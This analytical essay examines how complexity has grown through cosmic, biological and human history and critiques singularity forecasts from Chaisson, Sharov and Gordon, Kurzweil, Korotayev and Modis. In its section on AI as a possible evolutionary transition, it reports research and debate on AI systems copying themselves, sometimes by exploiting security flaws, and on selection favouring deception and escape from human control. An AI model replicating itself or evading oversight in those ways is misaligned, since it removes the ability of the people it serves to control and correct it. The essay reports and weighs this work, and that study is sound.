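Suppose a rack drawing 120 kilowatts answers 1,000 questions a second. Its owner replaces the chips with new ones of the same weight that do four times as many operations per unit of energy. The rack now answers 4,000 questions a second, and its energy rate density hasn't changed. If the owner instead runs the new chips at half the power to save on electricity, the rack answers 2,000 questions a second, twice as many as before the upgrade, while its energy rate density falls by half to 440,000. If a programmer then finds a method that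 needs a tenth of the operations, output rises tenfold and energy rate density stays the same.

Real computers have followed this pattern. Chaisson notes that the iPhone 4 had about the same energy rate density as a Cray supercomputer from decades earlier, but was about 100 times faster and 20,000 times cheaper. He adds that each generation of computers used less power per transistor. Energy rate density still rose, because the machines' mass fell faster than their power use.

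Makarieva and colleagues report an estimate that living things use a hundredth of the power of modern supercomputers per unit of area and carry out ten million times as many operations. By this estimate, life performs a billion times as many operations for the same energy. The figure depends on what counts as an operation in a cell, and its source counts every programmed change of state in a molecule during photosynthesis. Makarieva and colleagues add that even a correct count would leave out what the operations achieve. A cell uses the same energy to make a protein whether the protein helps it or comes from a virus, just as printing a book costs the same whatever the book is about.

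Chaisson argues that more information processing requires a greater density of energy. He is right for a given chip and program, since doing more of the same operations in the same mass takes more power. This stops being true once chips or programs improve, and machines would be improving both in an intelligence explosion.

Energy rate density is measured per gram, so it also does not reflect the amount of hardware. A million identical racks have the same energy rate density as one, although together they can do a million times the work. Total power demand grows with the number of racks, but that is a different measure.

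### A finding or a consequence of the measure?

Chaisson's claim that the singularity is nothing special follows largely from his choice of measure and his definition of a singularity. If every major milestone counts as one, there must have been many. His graph doesn't show how much each one mattered. He also assumes that people and machines differ from other complex systems only in degree. That may be right, but the energy data can't confirm it, because they would look much the same if it were wrong.

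If the AI systems in a data centre began to redesign their own software and became a thousand times more capable within a month, their energy rate density would still be 880,000, provided they ran on the same racks at the same power. Chaisson's graph would therefore show no break, although it is supposed to help us judge this kind of event.

Later effects might appear in the figure for society. If the new systems led to so much building that world energy use doubled while the population stayed the same, society's energy rate density would double to a million. The graph would show this change only after it had happened, and would show the same change if people had doubled their energy use by driving and air conditioning.

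The figure for society includes only human bodies in the mass, so it would rise in the outcome people fear, where machines keep running while the population shrinks, and it would be infinite if nobody were left.

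## Other measures of complexity and the shapes they give

Energy rate density stays the same when a computer gets better software, so it misses much of what people want to know about machine intelligence. Information seems a better measure, since programs, genomes and languages all consist of it. Researchers have counted it in several ways and got curves of different shapes.

### Functional DNA

Total genome size is a poor guide to complexity, as the lungfish shows. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) therefore counts only functional, non-redundant DNA, leaving out repeated sequences and spare copies. It plots the length of this DNA in the major groups of organisms against the date when each group appeared. On semi-logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 376 million years.

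Their explanation is that large genomes grow faster than small ones. A gene that makes DNA copying more accurate helps every other gene. New genes usually start as altered copies of old ones, so a large genome has more genes to copy. An animal with many cell types has more uses for a new gene. If these effects make growth proportional to size, the genome grows exponentially.

Sharov and Gordon then extend the line back to a single base pair, which it reaches 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. Earth is only 4.5 billion years old, so they conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived here as bacterial spores.

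Their figures don't fit together well. They say life took about 5 billion years to become as complex as bacteria, and give bacteria a genome of about 500,000 base pairs. Getting from 1 base pair to 500,000 takes 19 doublings, or 7.1 billion years at their rate. Bacteria would then have appeared 2.6 billion years ago, long after the earliest evidence of them.

*Life After Earth* (2013) objects that data are very scarce for the first 2 billion years of Earth's history, and that the extrapolation assumes a constant rate. It also points out that measurement errors tend to flatten a fitted line. A flatter line reaches one base pair at an earlier date, so the errors make life look older than it is.

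The result also depends heavily on which data go into the fit. *The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits an exponential to the average genome sizes of seven groups, the oldest dated to 560 million years ago. The curve doubles every 178 million years and gives a genome of about 800 base pairs at 3.8 billion years ago, so by this fit life could have started on Earth.

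Even where the data are good, the line follows only the most complex organisms of each period. Sharov and Gordon find that the largest genomes doubled in size every 756 million years among bacteria and every 1,080 million years among archaea, another group of simple cells. They suggest that growth sped up with the appearance of eukaryotes, the group with complex cells that includes animals and plants, so the full curve may rise slightly faster than exponentially.

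### From genomes to civilisation

A mouse is as complex as a human when complexity is measured by functional DNA. Sharov and Gordon think the difference lies in the mind, so they use other measures for recent history. Brain size among human ancestors doubled every 3.2 million years. The number of Chinese characters rose from 2,500 to 47,000 in 3,200 years. They describe this as a doubling every 825 years, though these figures give about 760. Scientific papers doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patents double about every 25 years. They conclude that the complexity of civilisation doubles roughly every 20 years.

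Although the doubling time has fallen from 376 million years to 20 years, Sharov and Gordon expect it to stay at that level. They see no sign of a technological singularity, which they define as intelligent machines replacing humans. They argue that people who predict one extrapolate from a single technology, but investment flows to whatever is limiting growth, so once computing is cheap, something else becomes the bottleneck. They also argue that the doubling time should remain stable because the genome's doubling time was stable for billions of years.

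The argument from stability is weak. By its proponents' own account, the doubling time was stable only while genomes were the main store of information, and it fell sharply when brains, and later language and writing, took over part of that role. If machines are another such store, the earlier falls suggest another. But this inference is also unreliable, because base pairs, brain volume, written characters and scientific papers measure different things. Doubling the size of a brain or the number of characters in a language also doesn't necessarily double its complexity.

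### Functional information

Another approach is to ask how rare a successful arrangement is among all the possible ones. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed this measure, functional information, in 2003. The formula is

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where E is a level of performance at some task, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform at least that well. The answer is in bits.

There are 4^5, or 1,024, possible RNA chains of five units, since each unit can be any of four kinds. If 64 of them stick to a certain molecule at least weakly and only one sticks tightly, then weak sticking has F = 1/16, or 4 bits of functional information, and tight sticking has F = 1/1,024, or 10 bits. Ten bits is the maximum for chains of this length, and each added unit raises the maximum by 2 bits.

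In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a new law of nature, that the functional information of a system will increase over time if the system undergoes selection for some function. They apply it to lifeless things as well as living ones. Stars and their explosions have turned hydrogen and helium into more than 100 elements. About 20 kinds of mineral formed around ageing stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds. Selection in these cases means that stable arrangements outlast unstable ones.

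The proposed law specifies the direction of growth but not its speed. Wong and colleagues say that evolution need not be continuous or permanent. A star that explodes stops forming new elements, for example, and a planet that freezes nearly stops forming new minerals. An exponential, an S-curve and a hyperbola are all compatible with the law.

The law may also be true almost by definition. If a process keeps producing new arrangements, some better than the old, and the better ones tend to last, then performance will improve and functional information will rise with it. The claim that stars, minerals and organisms all meet these conditions is more informative.

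Functional information is also impossible to calculate for most things of interest. The number of possible genomes of 500,000 base pairs has about 300,000 digits, and nobody can find out what fraction of them would produce a living bacterium. So nobody can plot functional information over the whole history of life.

AI training seems to meet the conditions of the law, since it keeps the changes to a model that improve its performance. But the number of bits gained may not reflect how much the improvement matters. If half of all programs that score 80% on a medical exam also score 90%, the higher score adds one bit, no matter how many patients it helps.

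### Digital data and living DNA

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, compare the data that people store digitally with the DNA in living things, counting four base pairs as one byte. People stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, some 500 times what they would need to record the genome of every person alive. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes.

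Digital storage had been doubling about every 2.5 years for three decades. Gillings and colleagues calculate that, if it keeps growing by 30–38% a year, it will match the DNA total in about 110 years. This requires 51 more doublings, which would take 110 years at 38% a year but 135 years at 30%. By their figures, the DNA total was nearly three thousand trillion times larger than the digital total, although their abstract describes the two as already similar in magnitude.

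The DNA total counts every copy. A human body has trillions of cells with almost the same genome in each, and all of them are included. A library with one genome from each of ten million species would be far smaller. Even if each were as large as the largest known genome, about 30 gigabytes, the library would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the digital storage of 2014. So machines either overtook life long ago or will need another century, depending on whether copies count. (The digital total includes copies too, such as the same film on a million laptops.)

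Measuring information flow gives yet another date. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* estimates that living things transmit about 10^24 bits per second, roughly a billion times as much as current technology. If technology's rate doubled every 2.5 years, it would match that of living things in about 75 years.

Gillings and colleagues also say that computers now match living things in processing speed. They base this on a comparison of all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007, at more than 10^18 instructions a second, with one human brain, at 10^15 to 10^17 operations.

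The amount of data stored is a poor measure of intelligence. A year of security footage takes up far more space than a chess program that can beat any human player. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the amount of stored data might hardly change.

### The major transitions in evolution

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the history of life as a short series of major transitions. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. DNA replaced RNA as the store of inherited information. Two simple cells merged to form the first complex cell, single cells gave rise to many-celled bodies, some insects began to live in colonies, and humans acquired language. In this theory, complexity grows in steps, each of which makes new kinds of organism possible, but there is no single quantity to plot.

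A seemingly sudden jump in complexity may look more gradual when examined closely. For example, Sharov and Gordon cite an estimate that the change from simple to complex cells involved as many as 100 separate innovations.

Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that the list combines two kinds of change. Some transitions, such as the arrival of DNA or language, alter how information is stored and passed on. Others also create a new individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so natural selection can act on it. A bee colony is an individual in this sense, and so is each bee.

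Rainey describes an experiment in which an outside rule makes selection act on groups. The experimenters set up 60 communities in small wells, each with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, started two new ones from each with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the other 30. Green bacteria grow slightly faster than red, and when the experimenters chose at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, the mixtures survived.

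Rainey thinks social rules could do the same for people and AI. If every child received an AI system copied from its parents' systems, human–AI pairs would have offspring that resembled them, and selection could act on the pairs. He expects the partners to become more dependent on each other over time, until the rule is no longer necessary. The experiment doesn't show this last step, because the bacteria stayed together only as long as someone kept selecting for yellow.

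### Is AI a major transition?

If a new way of storing and copying information is enough to count as a transition, there is a good case that AI and the digital systems it runs on qualify. Gillings and colleagues argue that a transition is already under way, because people can copy digital code almost without error and recombine it almost without limit.

Present AI does not meet the stricter requirement for a new individual. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) classes today's language models as systems that persist and improve without reproducing. They can change the conditions in which humans evolve, but a new individual would require AI that reproduces and becomes bound to humans, or AI that children inherit. Rainey suggests that companies might meet the requirement early. If a firm's routines and decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system,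 hire new staff and produce a "descendant" of the firm. He warns that humans might end up like mitochondria, the descendants of free-living bacteria that now supply our cells with energy and have lost most of their genes.

Szathmáry thinks AI could bring about a transition in which it dominates or replaces humans. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which AI systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which systems spread without such control. They expect uncontrolled spread to favour deception and parasitism, as it has in very simple digital organisms. Breeding may not be safe either. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding has made farm animals easier to control, whereas AI developers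 select for intelligence, which makes deception and escape more likely. Any imperfect attempt to control copying would also favour the systems best at evading it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes how close this is, arguing that AI is still domesticated. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, selects new versions largely by their scores on tests that people chose. He adds that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He thinks some AI will probably escape human control eventually, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

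In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. They accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. For evolution to take over, the copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates without people choosing among them. Much of the reply is an appeal to precaution, which is a reason to restrict copying early but not evidence that a transition is near.

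The studies weaken one of Sharov and Gordon's reassurances. In 2013 they saw no danger from machines until the machines could fully reproduce themselves, which they did not expect soon. Software that copies itself partly meets that condition, although it still relies on people to build the computers.

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks takes a middle position in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). He says AI systems are growing more complex and beginning to work in teams, as the parts of organisms did in earlier major transitions, but that the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He would count either a new realm of intelligent life or a new kind of individual made of humans and machines as a major transition.

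Even if AI qualifies, we could not infer from that how fast it will develop. In Gillings and colleagues' timeline, complex cells appeared a billion years after DNA took over from RNA, and animals with nervous systems appeared roughly two billion years later. Digital storage went from holding less than 1% of the world's recorded information to more than 99% in under 30 years.

### Why complexity can fall while entropy rises

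When someone pours cream into coffee, the two liquids start in separate layers, form swirls and end as a uniform brown. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, rises throughout, but the interesting patterns exist only in the middle. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) set out to measure this in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*.

They simulated the cup as a grid of squares with cream at the top and coffee at the bottom. In the main version, each square holds one particle, and the program repeatedly swaps neighbouring particles of different kinds. To measure complexity, they blurred the picture by averaging over small blocks of squares, then estimated the blurred picture's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest complete description. No program can calculate this exactly in general, so they used the size of a compressed file as an estimate.

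A short description is enough at the start ("cream above, coffee below") and at the end ("the same brown everywhere"). In between, a description has to trace the ragged boundary between the liquids, which takes roughly one height for each column of the grid. This fits the paper's finding that peak complexity is comparable to the width of the cup. The paper shows the peak in simulations and leaves a mathematical proof as an open problem. It does prove that complexity never becomes large if the particles move independently and can pass through each other.

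Complexity falls only if the picture is blurred. Without blurring, a full description of the mixed cup would have to give the position of every particle, so complexity would be highest at the end.

Aaronson and colleagues suggest that the universe follows the same course, with no complex structures at the Big Bang and none after the last black holes have evaporated. This is very weak evidence about machines in the coming centuries, because the cup is a closed system, while Earth receives energy from the Sun and sheds heat into space. The simulation also gives no date for the peak, so it can't support a forecast such as Modis's bell curve, which puts the peak near the present.

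| Measure | Period | Shape | Implication for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional DNA | First cells to mammals, extended back to 9.7 billion years ago | Exponential or slightly faster | None directly, because it misses brains and technology |
| Functional information | Early universe to today | Rising, at no set rate | AI should gain functional information while selection continues, at an unknown speed |
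| Stored digital data | Mid-1980s to 2014, extended by 110 years or more | Exponential | Digital data may exceed all living DNA after about 2120, whatever machines can do by then |
| Major transitions | About 4 billion years | Steps | AI could be another step, fast or slow |
| Complexity of the blurred coffee cup | From separate layers to full mixing | Rise, then fall | No forecast for a planet supplied with energy |

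## Milestone lists and the hyperbolic fit

The major transitions in evolution don't come with a quantity to plot, but any list of dated events can be plotted by how quickly the events follow each other. Several researchers have compiled lists of milestones from the first stars or the first cells to the Internet, and they treat the shrinking gaps between milestones as a measure of how fast complexity is growing.

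### From dates to a rate

Dividing 1 by the number of years between each event and the next turns the dates into a growth curve. If the Industrial Revolution came around 1775 and the next milestone around 1900, the gap is 125 years, and the rate in 1775 was 1/125, or 0.008 events a year.

The best-known graph of this kind is Ray Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It illustrates his "law of accelerating returns", the idea that the pace of change in evolving systems tends to increase exponentially. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how Kurzweil applies this law to everything from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to life, brains and technology. He expects it to lead in the mid-2040s to the singularity, when human and artificial intelligence merge. One version of the graph plots the time to the next event against the time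 before the present, both on logarithmic axes, and the points lie close to a straight line.

Kurzweil took his data from Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined 13 lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and a list from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists contained 302 dates, which he merged into 28 "canonical" milestones. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang, so his version has 27. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. He calculated the added complexity from these assumptions and the dates, with no separate measurement, so a milestone with half the usual gap after it adds twice the usual complexity by definition.

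The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of 20 "biospheric revolutions". It begins with the origin of life 4 billion years ago and ends with the information revolution of 1950 and the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), Panov says there is no exact method for choosing such events, and that any of his dates could move by up to 30% of its distance from the present without affecting his analysis.

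### A curve that ends in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned both lists into rates and looked for the formula that fitted them best. He tried curves of the form

rate = C/(t* − t)^β

where t is the date, t* is the finite-time singularity, and C and β are constants. For Modis's list he found t* = 2029, C = 2.054 and β = 1.003, with an R² of 0.9989. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect score.) For Panov's list he found t* = 2027, C = 1.886 and β = 1.01, with an R² of 0.9991. Since both exponents are so close to 1, he simplified the formulas to 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t).

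The table compares some of the gaps in Modis's list with those that the simplified formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next milestone (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| Cambrian explosion, land plants | 430 million | 220 million | 209 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
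| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 17,400 |
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | 17 |

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic. The rate doubles each time the number of years left until 2029 halves. A doubling that started in 29 CE took 1,000 years, and one that started in 1829 took 100. An exponential with Kurzweil's fixed doubling time of ten years would fit the data very poorly. Modis's list has one milestone in the 45 years after 1950. Halving that rate for each earlier decade would give one milestone every 47 million years in 1750.

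The confusion probably comes from Modis's graphs, which plot complexity against the number of the milestone instead of its date. In his exponential fit, the rate rises by a factor of 2.13 from each milestone to the next. Because the milestones arrive faster and faster, this exponential growth per milestone is hyperbolic growth over time.

The running total of milestones has a different shape again. If n is the total, its growth rate is dn/dt = C/(t* − t), and integrating this gives

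n = A − C·ln(t* − t)

where A is a constant. With C = 2.054, the total rises by about 4.7 each time the remaining time falls to a tenth. The formula gives as many milestones between 2 billion and 200 million years before the end as between 20 years and 2 years before it. The total still becomes infinite at t*, because the remaining time can fall to a tenth any number of times.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives the same curves from the idea that new things are combinations of old ones. If every milestone multiplies the number of workable combinations by a fixed factor, the rate rises exponentially with the number of milestones, which gives the formula above. The factor is 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's. The infinity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. With discrete time steps, the total grows explosively but stays finite at every date.

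### Testing the formula in 2026

The end dates are now close enough to test. Integrating the first formula from the start of 2000 to early December 2026 gives

2.054 × ln(29/2.07) ≈ 5.4

so there should have been about five milestones in that time, and they should now be arriving at about one a year. The second formula, if it ends on 1 January 2027, gives about 11 since 2000 and one every two weeks now.

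These totals are somewhat too high because of how Korotayev calculates the rates. He assigns the average pace over each gap to the year the gap starts, when the pace should still have been slower. Integrating the first formula over Modis's whole list gives 40 milestones after the first, while the list has 26. Working forward one gap at a time avoids most of this error. Modis dates the Internet to about 1995, 34 years before the end, so the next gap should be 34/2.054, or 16.6 years. By this calculation, milestones were due in 2011, 2020, 2024 and August 2026, and the next is due in late 2027.

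Whether the predicted milestones arrived depends on what counts as a milestone. Modis sets a high standard, counting the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as a single milestone. His own exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he reports in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none appeared. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as the latest milestone and rates it about as important as the Internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a list that also ends with AI. By his standard, there has been one milestone since the Internet, while the formula gives four.

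A more generous judge could add the smartphone, gene editing and mRNA vaccines and get four. Someone could also split AI into several milestones, although Modis's way of merging events would make it one. Nobody set a standard in advance, so the forecast can't clearly succeed or fail.

The blogger Kevin Drum tried a cruder test in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present, so Drum extended it and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid" and said that the graph shows only that change has accelerated in the past. His objection is fair because the graph, like Chaisson's, counts time back from the present, so its end date depends on when it was drawn. Korotayev avoids this problem by estimating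 the end date from the data. Kurzweil also bases his forecasts mainly on trends in computing, so a shortage of recent milestones doesn't refute those forecasts.

### Why almost any such list gives a hyperbola

The close fit looks like strong evidence for a law of history, but simple algebra produces most of it. Suppose the events on a list are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is q times closer to the end date than the one before. If one event happens x years before the end, the next happens x/q years before it. The gap between them is x − x/q, or x·(q − 1)/q, so

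rate = 1/gap = [q/(q − 1)]/x

This is Korotayev's formula with an exponent of exactly 1 and C = q/(q − 1). It holds whether the events are important or trivial. A list with events 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million years before the end, and so on, would have an R² of 1. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) used this argument against Kurzweil soon after his book came out, and suggested that authors spread their events evenly along a timeline marked in powers of ten.

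A list by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber shows how easily this can happen. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counts back from an end date of 2040 by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 human lifetimes of 80 years each. Within about 10% of each date, he finds something important, such as the start of farming, the invention of writing or the first steam engines. Here q is 2, so C is also 2 and the rate is 2/(2040 − t), which is Korotayev's first formula with slightly different numbers. Schmidhuber then advises readers to be skeptical of his list, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the great event himself, and so may have noticed only the patterns that suited him.

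The spacing doesn't even have to be regular. If someone scattered 27 dates at random along a logarithmic timeline from 10 billion years ago to the 1990s, the exponent would usually come out within 0.08 of 1, and R² would be around 0.96. The formula would typically miss the individual gaps by a factor of two or three, but errors of that size barely lower R² when the rates range over about eight powers of ten. Korotayev's formula misses the gaps in Modis's list by about a fifth on average, and by much more for the first stone tools, yet its R² is 0.9989. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) argues against Kurzweil that a high R² doesn't prove that a curve fits well.

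So the exponent and most of the R² need no special explanation. But both lists are more regular than random dates would be, and that does need explaining.

### How people choose and merge events

Much of the regularity in Modis's list comes from his method. He sorted his 302 dates into time periods that get longer on a logarithmic scale further into the past. He chose their lengths so that each period would contain one cluster of dates, and each cluster became a milestone. This tends to produce milestones roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

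Sagan's calendar, one of the 13 lists, has a different pattern because its format is different. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one year, so a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. By Modis's dates, the calendar has 14 events between 620 million and 82 million years ago, spaced 38 to 50 million years apart. In the last 4,800 years it has an event every 400 or 500 years. The pace does not accelerate within either period. It jumps only when Sagan switches from days to seconds. Modis therefore suspected that Sagan was filling time slots instead of following the events. The same suspicion applies to lists with logarithmic time slots, where filling the slots would produce a hyperbola.

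Merging also affects distant events far more than recent ones. Modis's Cambrian milestone includes the first vertebrates, land plants, insects, amphibians, trees and reptiles, which Sagan spread over 160 million years. Four separate milestones fall within the last 225 years. Averaging shifts the dates as well. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, but its milestone is dated to 54.6 million years ago. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), another of Modis's papers, acknowledges that the averaging makes some events look misdated.

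Memory may also make history seem to accelerate, even before anyone writes a list. Schmidhuber suggests that people give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. A historian in 1525 might have noted Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalls a similar feeling from childhood, that the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights movement and the social movements of the 1960s were leading to a singularity around 1969.

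Modis has had the same doubt about his own milestones. In a 2012 comment that he quotes in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he asks whether there may be no large-scale acceleration at all, and mentions that someone had just told him to include Facebook. His 2025 list starts with the domestication of fire, and he argues that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything of the greatest importance in such a short period. But that period spans hundreds of thousands of years, and written records cover only about the last 5,000.

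The acceleration could still be real, and few people would doubt that technology changed more in the 20th century than in any century of the Stone Age. The objection is that the lists can't show how much change has sped up, or whether the increase follows a hyperbola. Measures that don't require anyone to judge importance can produce a different curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* finds that the number of US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that, with no finite-time singularity.

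Population growth may also explain the acceleration, since more people would have more ideas. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) compares Modis's milestones with world population and finds the ratio in its title roughly constant over the last 2,000 years. With 8 billion people, that ratio gives one milestone about every six years, while Korotayev's first formula gives one a year. Both approaches give about four or five milestones since 2000, so the total so far can't show which fits better, but the next decade could.

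### How firm is the end date?

The end date depends mainly on a few modern milestones. Moving it by 25 years changes the time between the start of farming and the end date by only about 0.2%, and the change is even smaller for earlier events. Modis had to supply most of the 20th-century milestones himself, because Sagan's was the only other list that covered the century.

These milestones give different end dates. If C stays at 2.054, we can calculate the end date from any single gap by multiplying the gap by C and adding the result to the year the gap starts. The gap after the Renaissance gives 2106, the gap after the Industrial Revolution gives 2032, and the next two gaps give 2003 and 2042.

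The end date also depends on the fitting method. Panov assumed that the time remaining until the end date shrank by the same factor from each revolution to the next. He found a factor of 2.67 and an end date of 2004, plus or minus 15 years. Korotayev's analysis of the same list gave 2027. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko had found a date of 1981 for another series of milestones.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* lists Modis's dates as years before 2020, but he counted from 2000. This mistake would put the Internet and the human genome in 2015. The paper concludes that a reliable end date is almost impossible to obtain. Korotayev himself expects no explosion around 2029 and thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point.

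### Two lists with no shared sources

Korotayev has a serious reply to the charge of selection. He says he strongly doubted both lists and had many complaints about their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind when they gave almost the same formula. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and neither knew of the other's project. Modis used Western sources, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works published in Russian, and they had no source in common. (Panov's later English version cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev analysed the earlier Russian one.) The lists differ in length, and only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both.

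This makes it unlikely that one person's tastes produced the curve, but the two authors could still have shared a habit, even with independent sources. Each set out to cover at least 4 billion years, up to his own time, in 20 to 30 events. Nearly any list that does this will have an exponent close to 1, because its dates have to be spread over many powers of ten.

The constants are less impressive than they look for a similar reason. By the two authors' own fits, the pace rises by a factor of 2.67 per milestone in Panov's list and 2.13 in Modis's, which is a considerable difference. The formula C = q/(q − 1) turns these into 1.6 and 1.9, which look much more alike. (Uneven spacing makes Korotayev's fitted values somewhat higher.)

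The end dates agree partly because the lists are most alike in their last gap, which affects the end date most. That gap starts in 1950 in both lists and lasts 41 years in Panov's and 45 in Modis's. Both curves therefore have to reach nearly the same height in 1950 and become infinite some time after the 1990s.

Both men also drew on common knowledge, even though they read different books. Panov's revolutions include the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and of the Neogene and Quaternary periods. Geologists everywhere use these divisions, so they had already selected some of the milestones before either man began his list.

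A better test would use lists from earlier centuries. If a list made in 1900 pointed to a date soon after 1900, the end date would probably depend on when the author lived. If it pointed to the 2020s, Korotayev's case would be much stronger. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams tried to calculate such a date from human history, and according to Korotayev he got two answers, 1921 and 2025.

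## The case that growth is levelling off

A hyperbola fitted to past milestones must stop matching the data by its end date, and several people who study lists of these milestones expect that to happen because growth slows down. They think the past acceleration was the lower half of an S-curve and that we now live near its inflection point. Theodore Modis has argued this since 2002, with dates and figures that we can check.

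### Modis's forecasts from 2002 to 2022

In 2002 Modis fitted an exponential and a bell curve to the complexity values of his 28 milestones. The bell curve describes the growth rate of a logistic curve, which rises and then falls. It fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and peaked around 1990. It put the next milestones in 2038, 2083 and 2152. On the exponential, milestones would have been five days apart by 2025, with none after 2026, which Modis thought absurd.

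Later papers give 2033 and 2078 for the next two milestones. The bell curve implied a gap of 38 years after the Internet, which the 2002 paper had counted from 2000 instead of 1995, the date of the Internet milestone.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) extended the argument to technologies and economies. Modis holds that every natural process that looks exponential is an S-curve. The two curves are hard to tell apart until the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling, when the exponential is 15% higher. He concludes from US oil production, transistors per chip and world population that growth starts to affect society seriously at 7–13% of its ceiling. If so, anything already transforming society could grow at most 14-fold from its current level.

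Several of the chapter's forecasts have failed:

- Modis expected fewer than three more doublings in the number of transistors per processor before a ceiling in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip with built-in graphics, had 57 billion in 2021, more than four doublings later.
- He thought Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans and would stop not far above 67% in the European Union. Both figures are now above 90%.
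- He expected US economic growth to slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.4% a year from then until 2024, faster than in the decade before.

The chapter also shows how much a ceiling depends on the data. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off at about 9 billion, while one fitted to population at 50-year intervals from 0 to 2000 levels off at 1.75 trillion. (The chapter also says that population had reached 23% of this second ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion.) Modis accepts that population might one day follow a new S-curve far above the lower ceiling.

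*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in 2022, argued that events had supported the bell curve, because the exponential predicted five milestones by 2021 and it identified none. But that exponential is a hyperbola as a function of time, so the missing milestones are evidence against an explosion by the early 2020s, not against milder acceleration.

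### The 2026 calculation

The latest version uses 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. As before, Modis treats them all as equally important, so he calculates the complexity each one adds as 1 divided by the number of years until the next. The Internet came 28 years before AI, so its value is 1/28, or 0.0357.

He then numbers the milestones from 1 to 14 and fits a bell curve to the values, using the number x in place of the date:

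complexity added = M·α / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x0)))·(1 + e^(α(x − x0)))]

Here x0 is the position of the peak, α sets how narrow the bell is, and M is the total complexity that all milestones, past and future, add. The fit gives x0 = 13.71, α = 0.8119 and M = 0.1849, with an R² of 0.980. At the peak both brackets equal 2, so the highest value is M·α/4, or 0.0375, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 years.

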